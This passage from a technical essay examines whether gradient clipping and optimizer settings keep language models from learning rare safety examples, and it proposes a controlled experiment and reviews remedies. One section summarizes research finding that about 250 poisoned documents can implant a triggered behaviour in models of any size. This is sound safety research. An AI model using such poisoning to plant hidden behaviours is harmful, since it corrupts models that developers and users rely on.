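| Gemma-3-1B | no | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | yes | 0% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | no | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |
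| VaultGemma-1B | yes | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45.0% |

Clipping raised the lowest tested frequency at which the model produced at least half the values from 10 to 50 repetitions for LLaMA and from 10 to 20 for Gemma-2. Only six frequencies were tested, so these jumps are coarse. Linear interpolation puts the halfway point at about 8.5 repetitions without clipping and 25 with it for LLaMA, and at about 5 and 12 for Gemma-2. By that estimate, clipping roughly tripled the number of repetitions needed for LLaMA and slightly more than doubled it for Gemma-2.

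Clipping had the opposite effect on Gemma-3. At 50 repetitions, it raised recovery from 61.7% to 83.3%, a gap well beyond the variation between seeds, and recovery also rose when the researchers sampled ten random outputs per value. The researchers don't explain the increase. Clipping also raised Gemma-3's accuracy on the sentence task, so the clipped run may have made more progress overall in the same number of steps. But VaultGemma improved even more on that task without recovering more values, so greater overall progress can't fully explain Gemma-3's result.

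With clipping, all four models scored about the same or higher on the ordinary tasks. LLaMA's accuracy on the sentence task rose from 78.8% to 80.7%, while its recovery of values repeated 10 times fell from 64.4% to 2.2%. A developer who watched only the task scores would have concluded that clipping helped. Reduced memorization is desirable for private data, but clipping could also keep a model from learning a rare safety lesson.

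AdamW cancels a constant reduction in gradient size, so the delay in LLaMA and Gemma-2 probably arose because clipping shrank the private values' gradients more than other gradients. Noor and colleagues don't report gradient norms by frequency, so this is unconfirmed. They also don't say whether the unclipped runs still clipped whole batches, as most training software does by default.

DP-SGD had a much larger effect than clipping alone, as in the digit experiment. None of the 9,600 recovery attempts on models trained with it succeeded, but LLaMA's accuracy on the sentence task fell to 47.4%.

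### Why a phone number is a poor stand-in for a safety rule

A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits of information, all new to the model. The choice between refusing and complying is only one bit, and a model that already refuses many requests only has to extend that behavior to new cases. A model may therefore need far fewer examples to learn a safety rule than to memorize a phone number.

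A value also counts as recovered only if every token is correct. If a value has 10 tokens and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it produces the whole value 60% of the time. At 80% per token, that falls to 11%. A moderate weakening of what the model learned can therefore look like near-total forgetting, but a refusal doesn't depend on exact wording in this way.

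The safety rule is also harder to learn than the phone number because a refusal has to carry over to new requests. The model only has to memorize the number, as with the invented biographies described earlier. Harmless requests that resemble a dangerous one also push the model towards answering, whereas nothing else in the training data conflicts with the phone number.

The experiment is good evidence that per-example clipping can delay learning from rare text in a language model, but it doesn't show that the factor of two or three applies to refusals. It also tested per-example clipping, whereas alignment training nearly always clips whole batches.

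### Whether safety cases have large gradients

Clipping shrinks a rare case's influence more than that of other cases only if the rare case has a large gradient or tends to share a batch with an example that does. Bach and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to examine which examples have large gradients among 10,000 instructions from Dolly, the benign dataset described earlier.

| | Small gradients | Moderate gradients | Large gradients |
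|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Average loss per token | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

They attribute the large gradients to the short target answers mentioned earlier. The two short-answer task types they name, classification and answering questions about a supplied passage, make up only 44% of the group, but the answers were clearly short, averaging 11.5 tokens.

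A rough calculation suggests that length and loss explain nearly all of the difference in gradient size. Supervised tuning usually averages the loss over tokens, so an answer's gradient should be inversely proportional to the square root of its length if its tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions. The answers in the large-gradient group are 17.5 times shorter than those in the small-gradient group, which would make their gradients about 4.2 times larger. Their loss is also 3.1 times higher. If gradient size is proportional to loss, the two effects together would make the gradients about 13 times larger, close to the measured ratio of 12.4.

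By the same reasoning, a rare safety example could have a gradient of almost any size. The gradient would be large for a one-line refusal to which the model assigns very low probability, and small for a long, careful refusal if the model already tends to refuse. Clipping would barely change the small gradient unless another example in the batch had a large one. DPO's loss normally sums over tokens, so longer responses would tend to have larger gradients. Nobody seems to have published gradient norms for examples of rare harms.

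Bach and colleagues also tested whether tighter clipping protects a model's existing safety. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on four benign datasets, one after another, in batches of 32, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded after each stage. Ordinary training already clipped the gradient of each whole batch at 1.0.

| Treatment | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Whole-batch clipping at 1.0 | 36.7% |
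| Whole-batch clipping at 0.5 | 31.2% |
| Whole-batch clipping at 0.1 | 32.4% |
| Training only on examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% |

The results at 1.0 and 0.5 each had a standard deviation of nearly 14 points, mostly because safety changed from one stage to the next, so the 5.5-point difference between them means little. The researchers conclude that the choice of training examples causes the damage, not the size of the steps.

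That may be right, but the comparison tests it only weakly. If most batches already exceeded a norm of 1.0, AdamW would have cancelled most of the effect of a lower threshold. Clipping each example separately would have tested the idea more directly, because it would have reduced the short-answer examples' share of each batch's gradient.

The training data also contained no safety examples. A rare safety example with a large gradient would presumably make the model safer, so shrinking that gradient could do harm.

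### Small amounts of safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained an early generation of open models for four passes in batches of 128. Harmful responses became less severe with only 100 added examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. This suggests that ordinary norm control did not badly suppress the uncommon examples. If it had, adding so few should have achieved little.

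When the training set included 100 safety examples, they made up 0.5% of the data, and about 47% of batches would have contained at least one. The paper gives no clipping threshold. Its training code came from Alpaca-LoRA, an open-source project built on Hugging Face's software, so whole-batch clipping was probably on at the default threshold of 1.0. It may not have taken effect often, because gradient norms in supervised tuning can stay well below 1.

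The safety examples were a random sample of questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, so most of them probably covered common harms. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their models remained more harmful for particular categories, such as hatred aimed at particular groups. They did find that models whose safety examples were questions were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models whose safety examples were instructions. Training on 2,000 safety examples also made the model needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that superficially resembled dangerous ones.

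Later work reached similar results with stronger models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as the full set of 40,000, and *STAR-1* (2025) aligned reasoning models with 1,000. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared random samples of 2,400 examples with the full datasets on a Llama 3.1 model. For one dataset of 19,000 examples, an average of 2.3% of responses were unsafe after training on the sample and 2.0% after training on the full set. For another, with 262,000 examples, the figures were 17.7% and 10.7%, so a small sample isn't always enough.

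However, a small safety dataset is different from a rare safety case. In these later studies, nearly every example in safety tuning was about safety, so the batches had no large group of ordinary examples for clipping to favour. These studies also compared datasets, not clipping settings. The 2023 experiment is closer to the question because it mixed a few safety examples into a much larger set.

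Li and colleagues built a set of 2,400 examples by picking prompts that each added new safety-related concepts, as measured by the model's internal activity. Many of those concepts may appear only a few times, which makes the set a promising place to look for rare harms. But the published scores average over whole benchmarks, so they don't show which concepts the model learned.

Small-data results may also overstate how much the model learned from the examples. *SafeSteer* (2026) needs only 100 training samples, but the method assumes that the model can already refuse, so the model mainly learns when to use an ability it has. Training a model to handle a harm unlike anything in its earlier training could take much more data.

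### A few hundred documents in a very large training set

The strongest evidence that a model can learn from a tiny share of its data comes from security research. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model an unwanted behaviour, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. A hundred documents weren't enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

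This counts against the idea that ordinary data keeps a model from learning rare examples. However, the documents were unusually easy to learn from, because they all taught the same behaviour in response to the same unusual cue and nothing in the remaining data contradicted them. They resemble examples of a distinctive new harm more than examples of a minority view on a common question.

The experiments provide less evidence about clipping. Souly and colleagues don't report a clipping threshold, and they didn't compare runs with and without clipping. Some of their runs resumed training of an existing open model with its original optimizer settings, so any clipping in the original run would have stayed in place. If clipping had cut each document's influence to 40% of its unclipped level, a model trained without clipping might have learned from 100 documents, and the published results would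 look the same.

Two of their other findings are relevant to norm control. At lower learning rates, the model needed several times as many examples, so anything that shortens steps without compensation could have a similar effect. The model also learned less from each example when many were packed into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of separate updates matters. A limit on step length would also produce this pattern, because a batch with many such examples can't move the model further than the limit allows.

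### No direct test

No published study appears to have varied gradient clipping or normalization and then measured what a language model learned from a rare kind of safety example. Xie and colleagues' reward-model comparison, described earlier, varied clipping but averaged its results over all safety pairs. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) studied which safety examples best protect a model during fine-tuning and found refusals particularly effective, but left a gradient-level explanation to future work.

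*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* is the closest template for a direct test. It recorded how often ratio clipping took effect for separate groups of problems throughout training. The problems had checkable answers and weren't about safety, but the same kind of measurement would work for rare harms.

### Designing the missing experiment

Preference training is the best place to start, because the Cantonese project found that DPO's gradient norms could be far above the usual clipping threshold. A researcher could include 100 pairs about one kind of harm in a set of 20,000 preference pairs. The other pairs must not cover that harm, and the model must handle it badly before training. An invented hazard, such as a fictional chemical with stated dangers, would make both conditions easy to check and avoid spreading dangerous information. A second version could use a real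 harm, where the model can draw on what it learned earlier.

The planted responses should be about as long as the others. Otherwise, an effect of how the loss weights tokens could be mistaken for an effect of clipping. Heimann and Jacob (2026) found in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* that in ordinary fine-tuning on legal questions, the answers received 5% of the weight in the loss while citations received 81%. A short refusal can also receive little weight. If a batch has one 20-token refusal and 31 answers of 300 tokens, and the code averages the loss over all tokens, the refusal gets 0.2% of the weight instead of the 3.1% it would get if every example counted equally.

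With the data fixed, the researcher would train the model under every combination of these settings:

| Factor | Settings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | none; whole batch at 1.0; whole batch at the median batch norm; per example at the median example norm | the per-example runs check that the test can detect underweighting |
| Batch size | 8, 32 and 128 pairs | 4%, 15% and 47% of batches contain a planted pair |
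| Optimizer | gradient descent with momentum; AdamW with $\beta_2$ of 0.999; AdamW with 0.95 | AdamW cancels a constant clip factor, and $\beta_2$ sets its memory |

That makes 36 combinations, or 180 runs at five seeds per combination, which is a lot but feasible with a model of about a billion parameters. A few combinations would be worth repeating with 25, 50, 200 and 400 planted pairs. The result could then be expressed, as in Noor and colleagues' study, as the number of examples the model needs before it handles half the test prompts correctly. If clipping halves the pairs' effective weight, that number should roughly double.

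Each combination needs its own learning rate. When *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* repeated its experiments without clipping, one of its two training objectives became less stable, while forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. A researcher who used the same rate for every combination could therefore mistake an effect of step size for an effect of clipping. The researcher should choose each rate by performance on ordinary pairs, as a developer would, and ignore performance on the planted category when choosing.

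Even with retuned learning rates, clipping changes both the total length of the steps and which batches' steps are shortened. To separate these effects, the researcher could save the clip factors from a clipped run, then train again on the same batches in the same order but with the factors shuffled among neighbouring steps. Total shrinkage would be about the same, but it would no longer fall on particular batches. If the model learned the planted harm better in the shuffled run, the difference would be due to the selective part of clipping.

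**Logging.** For whole-batch clipping, the effective weight is cheap to measure. Let $c_t$ be the clip factor at step $t$, $n$ the batch size, and $k_t$ the number of planted pairs in the batch. Then

$$\text{effective weight} = \frac{\sum_t k_t\, c_t \,/ \sum_t k_t}{\sum_t (n-k_t)\, c_t \,/ \sum_t (n-k_t)}.$$

The ratio divides the average clip factor for planted pairs by the average for all other pairs. A value near 1 would mean that clipping scaled both groups about equally, so any failure to learn must have another cause.

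Recording the planted pairs' own gradient norms takes longer, because the code has to compute each example's gradient separately. Bach and colleagues' selection method, which does this for about two thirds of the examples, made training take 1.5 times as long. Measuring a sample of pairs every 20 steps or so would add much less time. At the same steps, the code should record the dot product of the actual parameter update with the planted pairs' average gradient, since AdamW rescales the update after clipping. This estimates how far each step moved the model towards handling the harm correctly.

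The log should also break the gradient norm down by part of the network. In *Learnable Multipliers* (2026), a small set of added parameters had large gradients early in training, which triggered clipping at 1 even though the norm without them was well below that threshold. Clipping in such a case would shrink every example's gradient for a reason unrelated to rarity.

A model that fails on 1% of prompts about the planted harm has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent prompts without a failure, so a perfect score on 300 prompts still allows a failure rate near 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts. Bianchi and colleagues' test sets had 40 to 178 unsafe prompts each, and a perfect score on 40 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 7%. A researcher comparing two training methods needs about 435 prompts for each method to have an 80% chance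 of detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 10%.

More prompts can't make up for too few seeds, because every prompt in a run tests the same trained model. In the unclipped runs, Gemma-3's recovery of values repeated 50 times had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across seeds. If both methods varied that much, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 5 points with three seeds each and just under 3 points with ten.

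## Ways to protect rare cases, and what each costs

If the effective weight of rare pairs in a developer's logs is near 1, clipping is not a problem for those pairs. If the weight is much lower, the easiest remedies are to change the batches or the clipping threshold, without changing the loss.

### Evening out the clip factors

Larger batches make the clip factors more even. In the earlier example, where 1% of pairs were rare and only batches containing one exceeded the threshold of 1, going from 8 pairs to 128 raised a rare pair's effective weight from 0.52 to 0.78. But larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data, so the developer usually has to raise the learning rate. With 20,000 pairs, a pass takes 2,500 steps with batches of 8 and 156 with batches of 128.

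Stratified batches, which all contain the same number of rare pairs, work better than random batches of the same size. If the code draws 100 pairs at random, 37% of batches have no rare pair and the effective weight is 0.73. If every batch of 100 has exactly one, all the batches in this example have the same norm, so clipping scales them equally and the weight is 1. Stratifying takes no extra computing, but somebody has to label the pairs by category first, so it can't protect rare cases of a harm that nobody has thought of.

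Raising the clipping threshold needs no labels. In the example, a threshold of 2 leaves every batch unclipped, but it doubles the length of the steps on batches with a rare pair, so the developer has to retune the learning rate. A small increase may achieve nothing. In the larger Cantonese model's DPO run, the norm stayed around 50, so a threshold of 5 would still have clipped every batch, and Adam would have cancelled most of the difference.

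Oversampling means drawing rare pairs more often than they occur in the data. If a developer using batches of 8 raises their share of the training pairs from 1% to 10%, their total influence relative to ordinary pairs rises about 14-fold, mostly because they appear 11 times as often relative to ordinary pairs. The rest of the increase comes from more even clipping, which raises their effective weight from 0.52 to 0.68. The model also sees the same few pairs repeatedly, so it may memorize them.

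No published study appears to have tested any of these changes on rare safety examples.

### Extra weight that clipping cancels

Developers often try to protect a category by multiplying its loss by a constant. If a batch exceeds the threshold both before and after the multiplication, scaling its whole loss by $\lambda > 0$ does nothing, because

$$C\,\frac{\lambda \bar g}{\|\lambda \bar g\|} = C\,\frac{\bar g}{\|\bar g\|}.$$

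Weighting one example in a mixed batch still works because it changes the direction of the average gradient. The table uses the earlier batch, with an ordinary gradient of (1, 0), a rare gradient of (0, 4) and a clipping threshold of 1.

| Change | Update, whole-batch clipping | Update, per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.24, 0.97) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Triple the whole batch's loss | (0.24, 0.97) | (0.50, 0.50) |
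| Triple the rare example's loss | (0.08, 1.00) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Include the rare example three times | (0.08, 1.00) | (0.25, 0.75) |

Under whole-batch clipping, tripling the rare example's loss raises its contribution to the step only from 0.97 to 1.00, but cuts the ordinary example's contribution by two thirds. The clipped step has a fixed length, so giving one example more weight reduces what the others contribute.

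Loss weights fail when one example supplies nearly all of a batch's gradient. This may happen late in a run like the smaller Cantonese model's, when a batch has only one pair that the model still gets wrong. Tripling that pair's loss leaves the clipped step almost unchanged. Oversampling still helps because it puts the pair in more batches. Loss weights fail in the same way if the code fills each batch from a single category.

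Under per-example clipping, tripling the rare example's loss has no effect, because its gradient already exceeds the threshold. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* raises this problem for private training, where the code has to clip the weighted gradient to limit each record's influence. A developer who doesn't need privacy can apply the weight after clipping, which would give an update of (0.50, 1.50) in the table's example.

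### When the code clips each example

Researchers have studied remedies for per-example clipping mostly in differentially private training on images and census records. In alignment, these remedies matter mainly to developers who train with differential privacy or clip very small micro-batches.

Xu and colleagues proposed DPSGD-F, which gives each group its own threshold. At every step, the code counts the share of each group's gradients that exceed a base threshold $C_0$ and compares it with the share for the whole batch. The threshold for group $k$ is

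$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{share of group } k \text{ above } C_0}{\text{share of the batch above } C_0}\right).$$

If $C_0$ is 1 and 30% of the batch's gradients exceed it, a rare group with 90% of its gradients above $C_0$ gets a clipping threshold of 4, and a group with 15% above gets a threshold of 1.5.

On the digit task, DPSGD-F reduced the drop in accuracy from 68.1 points to 4.3 on the rare 8s and from 7.1 to 2.8 on the 2s. A higher threshold for every group doesn't explain this, because DPSGD-F's largest group threshold was close to 3, and ordinary DP-SGD with a threshold of 3 still lost 20.1 points on the 8s.

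Esipova and colleagues designed DPSGD-Global-Adapt to work without group labels. It sets a bound $Z$ meant to exceed nearly every gradient norm in the batch and multiplies all gradients below it by the same factor, $C_0/Z$. This preserves their relative sizes, so the direction of their sum doesn't change. The code clips any gradient above $Z$ to length $C_0$, then raises $Z$ if too many gradients exceeded it and lowers it otherwise. An earlier method by Bu and colleagues, DPSGD-Global, used a fixed $Z$ and discarded the gradients above it, which often come from underrepresented groups.

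The table shows their comparison on the digit task, with nearly the same privacy guarantee for all four private methods.

| Method | Needs group labels | Accuracy on rare 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | no | 84.3% | 98.0% |
| DP-SGD | no | 26.3% | 89.0% |
| DPSGD-F | yes | 59.3% | 89.5% |
| DPSGD-Global | no | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | no | 65.5% | 92.0% |

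DPSGD-F did much worse here than in Xu and colleagues' own test, losing 24.9 points on the 8s. The two teams used different networks, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on the set-up. In a second test, on photographs of faces, global scaling raised accuracy on people wearing glasses from 74.0% to 84.5%, compared with 89.7% without privacy. But Demelius and colleagues found that global scaling didn't reliably reduce the disparity on other datasets.

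Global scaling is equivalent to clipping each example's gradient at $Z$ and then multiplying it by $C_0/Z$. Gradients shorter than $Z$ are only multiplied by $C_0/Z$, and longer ones end up at length $C_0$. Without noise, a developer can get the same effect by raising the per-example threshold to $Z$ and adjusting the learning rate. Raising the learning rate to compensate also removes the main drawback that Esipova and colleagues mention, which is slower training when $Z$ is large.

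Thresholds that adapt can also fall too far, as in the earlier toy problem where the estimate collapsed to the majority's value. Zhao and colleagues fix this with a floor, $C_{\text{LB}}$. If $s_t$ is the share of gradients longer than 2.5 times the current threshold, the next threshold is

$$C_{t+1} = \max\!\left(C_{\text{LB}},\; C_t\, e^{0.2\,(s_t - 0.5)}\right).$$

On two image datasets, the floor raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points on average compared with adaptive clipping without a floor, and by more than 5 points compared with a constant threshold. On census data, it did about as well as a constant threshold.

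But the floor has to be high enough. In the toy problem, a floor of 0.6 gives the correct answer of 0.4, but with a floor of 0.3 the estimate can still settle at 0.2. The code needs no group labels during training, but a developer would need them to check whether the floor protects a particular group.

A floor might also help whole-batch methods such as ZClip, which base their threshold on recent gradient norms. In the earlier example, ZClip cut a gradient of norm 100 to about 0.01 because recent gradients had been small. With a floor of 1, the clipped gradient would have been about 100 times as large. Nobody seems to have tried this in preference training.

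*SoftAdaClip* replaces the hard limit with a smooth curve, so a larger gradient stays somewhat larger after clipping. In its tests, smoothing improved fairness only when combined with an adaptive threshold.

ASC, from *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, changes the sampling as well. It gives each group a weight and regularly raises the weights of groups with high loss. A group with a weight of 0.5 then fills half of the next batch. Sampling gives steadier updates than loss weighting because each update uses more examples from the group. If a group with 1% of the data must account for half of a 100-example update, loss weighting relies on about one example from that group, while sampling uses 50. ASC achieved substantially higher accuracy on the worst group than earlier private methods, without lowering average accuracy. It needs a group label for every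 training example.

Several of the drawbacks in this research exist only because of privacy requirements. Noise has to grow with the largest clipping threshold, so raising the threshold to protect one group adds noise for every group. Oversampling exposes a record more often, so ASC has to set a lower threshold for a group that it samples heavily. The counts in DPSGD-F also need noise. A developer without a privacy requirement can ignore these drawbacks, and can usually avoid the underlying problem by clipping the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's.

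### Optimizer settings

Adam with a short memory gives rare tokens too little probability. In Kar's small language model, raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 or switching to AMSGrad removed most of that bias. So did Coupled Adam, by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk. It replaces each token's own $v$ in the output layer with the average over the whole vocabulary, so one token's absence hardly changes the divisor. Coupled Adam raised the probability of rare tokens to 84% of their true frequency and fitted the data about as well as AMSGrad.

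All three changes are easy to make, but each has a drawback. With a longer memory, one large gradient shortens the following steps for longer, which makes whole-batch clipping more useful. With AMSGrad, the effect of a spike never fades. Sharing $v$ probably gives up Adam's faster learning on rare tokens, because rare and common tokens then have the same divisor.

Kar expects the bias to affect only extremely rare tokens in pre-training, where a batch can contain millions of tokens. In fine-tuning with small batches and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it could affect a substantial part of the vocabulary. But refusals consist mostly of common words, so these settings are unlikely to be the main remedy for rare harms. Kar's experiments didn't include safety training.

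### Training for the worst-off group

The remedies so far try to restore the weight that the loss function prescribes. A developer may think that this weight is too low to begin with. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, changed the objective so that training minimizes the highest DPO loss of any group instead of the average:

$$\min_\pi \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g).$$

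Here $\pi$ is the model and $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds the preference pairs from group $g$. (They call the method GRPO, but it has nothing to do with the reinforcement-learning algorithm of that name.) A group can be a set of annotators or a topic, so a rare harm could be a group of its own. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a preference pair and compute its loss.
2. Raise the weight $\alpha_g$ of the pair's group, by more if the loss is high or the group is small, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
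3. Take a gradient step on the pair, multiplied by $\alpha_g$ and divided by the group's share of the data.

This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tried on language models in preference training. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on opinion data from different countries. The worst-performing groups improved significantly, and the gaps between groups narrowed.

The result depends heavily on whether the prompt identifies the user's group. Suppose one group, 80% of annotators, always prefers response A, and the other 20% always prefer B. Ordinary training without clipping gives A a probability of 0.80. The group-robust objective gives it 0.50, because any other value raises one group's loss above the other's. Each minority label then counts four times as much as each majority label. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this compromise by adding the group to the prompt, so the model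 can learn A for one group and B for the other. That requires knowing a user's group when the model is in use, which may be impractical or intrusive.

Clipping can also undo the group weights. If each step uses one pair, as in the published algorithm, whole-batch clipping would remove the weight from every gradient that exceeds the threshold. Mixed batches mostly avoid this, and so does drawing pairs in proportion to the group weights, as ASC does.

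Wrong labels can also distort the weights. If 20% of a group's labels are random errors, even the best possible model has an average loss of 0.50 on that group, compared with 0.69 for a model that has learned nothing. The group therefore looks poorly learned however long training runs, and it keeps receiving weight that other groups could have used. Genuine disagreement within a group has the same effect. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and also consider a compromise between the worst group and the average.

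### Separating safety gradients from the rest

Another approach computes a separate gradient for safety and stops other training from opposing it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, designed such a method for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, which may contain harmful examples. At each step the code computes a gradient $g_u$ on the customer's data and a gradient $g_s$ on a small trusted safety set. If the two conflict, meaning that $g_u \cdot g_s < 0$, it removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient:

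$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s.$$

The update is then $g_u' + \rho\, g_s$, where $\rho$ sets the weight on safety. For example, if $g_u = (3, -1)$ and $g_s = (0, 1)$, simple addition gives (3, 0), which makes no progress on safety, while SafeGrad with $\rho = 1$ gives (3, 1).

The safety gradient comes from matching the original model's full output probabilities on 100 harmful prompts. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on data with 5% to 25% harmful examples, then used a classifier to flag unsafe responses to 1,000 test prompts.

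| Method | Unsafe, 5% harmful data | Unsafe, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, average over five ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning. A version that trained on written refusals instead of the original model's probabilities used about twice the resources of ordinary fine-tuning. When 20% of the training data was harmful, this version's unsafe rate was 11.7%, compared with 4.4% for the full method and 32.7% for mixing in safety examples.

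It is hard to tell how much the removal step contributes, because SafeGrad also draws a separate safety batch at every step. Like stratified batches, this puts safety data in every update, however small the safety set is. On a purely benign dataset, the two gradients were almost at right angles, so there was little conflict to remove.

SafeGrad trains the model to keep behaving like the original, so it can't teach it to refuse a harm that the original never learned to refuse. It also protects only the average safety gradient, and a harm that appears in only one of 100 safety examples has little influence on that average.

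Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a related idea to preference pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, RACO, computes a DPO gradient for each objective and sums the two gradients using weights the developer chooses. It then adds a correction towards whichever mixture of the two gradients best helps the objective that is improving least.

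RACO clips the mixture's coefficients rather than the gradient's length, so no coefficient in the correction can exceed the developer's weight for that objective. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, and the calculated correction is 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness. Clipping reduces the harmlessness coefficient from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves helpfulness at 0.3, so the correction becomes 60% helpfulness and 40% harmlessness. This keeps the correction from overriding the developer's priorities, and it improved the trade-off in tests on summaries. But if a developer made a rare harm its own objective with a weight of 0.01, the same rule would sharply limit protection against that harm.

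Chen and colleagues compared RACO with two other methods on four models at three weightings. GPT-5.1, judging mainly by harmlessness, preferred RACO's responses more than half the time in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts. A test that small would give each win rate a standard error of about 5 points, so many individual results could be due to chance. The scores also combine all kinds of harm.

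### Making rare failures appear

In reinforcement learning, changing the norm control does little for a failure that the model almost never produces. A developer can do more by rewording the request so that the failure becomes common enough to sample. Raising the failure's probability from 0.1% to 5% makes its average effect on the model about 40 times as large.

To find such prompts, a developer needs to sample about 3,000 responses to each one for a 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% failure. It makes sense to do this before training and save the failures, because a saved failure can be used as the rejected response in a preference pair. The model then trains on it in every pass through the data, whether or not it would have produced it again. If the model almost always fails, the developer can write the missing safe response. Scoring safety separately from quality, as described earlier, keeps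 a failure from being hidden in the total score when it appears.

If training concentrates on targeted prompts, which are worded to provoke failures, the model may learn to refuse requests with that wording whether or not they are harmful. Adding harmless requests with similar wording would help the model distinguish them from harmful ones. No published experiment seems to have measured how well targeted prompts work for rare safety failures.

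### What clipping still protects

Turning clipping off would remove the uneven clip factors, but it could end the run, as happened to the unclipped model in the ZClip experiments.

Resistance to wrong labels is a weak reason to keep a low whole-batch threshold, because a mislabelled pair still dominates its own batch. Stability is a better reason, but it doesn't require clipping every step. In the larger Cantonese model's DPO run, a threshold of 200 would have left nearly every batch unclipped while still more than halving a tenfold spike.

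### The price of extra weight

Giving one group more weight can shift the harm to another. Xu and colleagues also tried weighting each group in inverse proportion to its size. On the digit task, the 8s and the 2s each lost 15.1 points of accuracy, which was much less than the 8s lost under ordinary DP-SGD but twice what the 2s lost. On the unbalanced Dutch census data, women went from losing 24.0 points to gaining 2.5, while men's loss grew from 8.6 points to 14.2.

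Repeating rare pairs also risks memorization. If 100 rare pairs fill half of every 64-pair batch, the model sees each one about 100 times in the number of steps an ordinary pass through a 20,000-pair dataset takes. SafeGrad, which also reuses a small safety set throughout training, offers some evidence on how much this matters. With only 10 safety examples, the unsafe rate was 4.6% when the model learned to match the original model's probabilities, but 31.5% when it learned written refusals. Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to the richer information in the probabilities, but memorizing the ten refusals would produce the same pattern.

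Small categories are also more likely to have an unusually high share of wrong labels. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a category with ten pairs has a 7% chance of containing at least three wrong ones. In a category with 1,000 pairs, an error rate of 30% or more is practically impossible. Oversampling the ten pairs also repeats any wrong labels, so it is worth having several people check the labels first.

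Putting more weight on safety can also make a model less useful. When Yi and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100, the unsafe rate fell by at most one point, from 4.4% to 3.4%, and task accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. Most of the safety gain came by $\rho = 10$, but accuracy kept falling after that. Their task was judging whether film reviews were positive, which wouldn't reveal needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues tested for needless refusals and found many after training on 2,000 safety examples. They added new examples instead of upweighting old ones, but upweighting a few refusals could have the same effect. A developer who does this should test harmless requests that resemble the rare harm as well as the harm itself.
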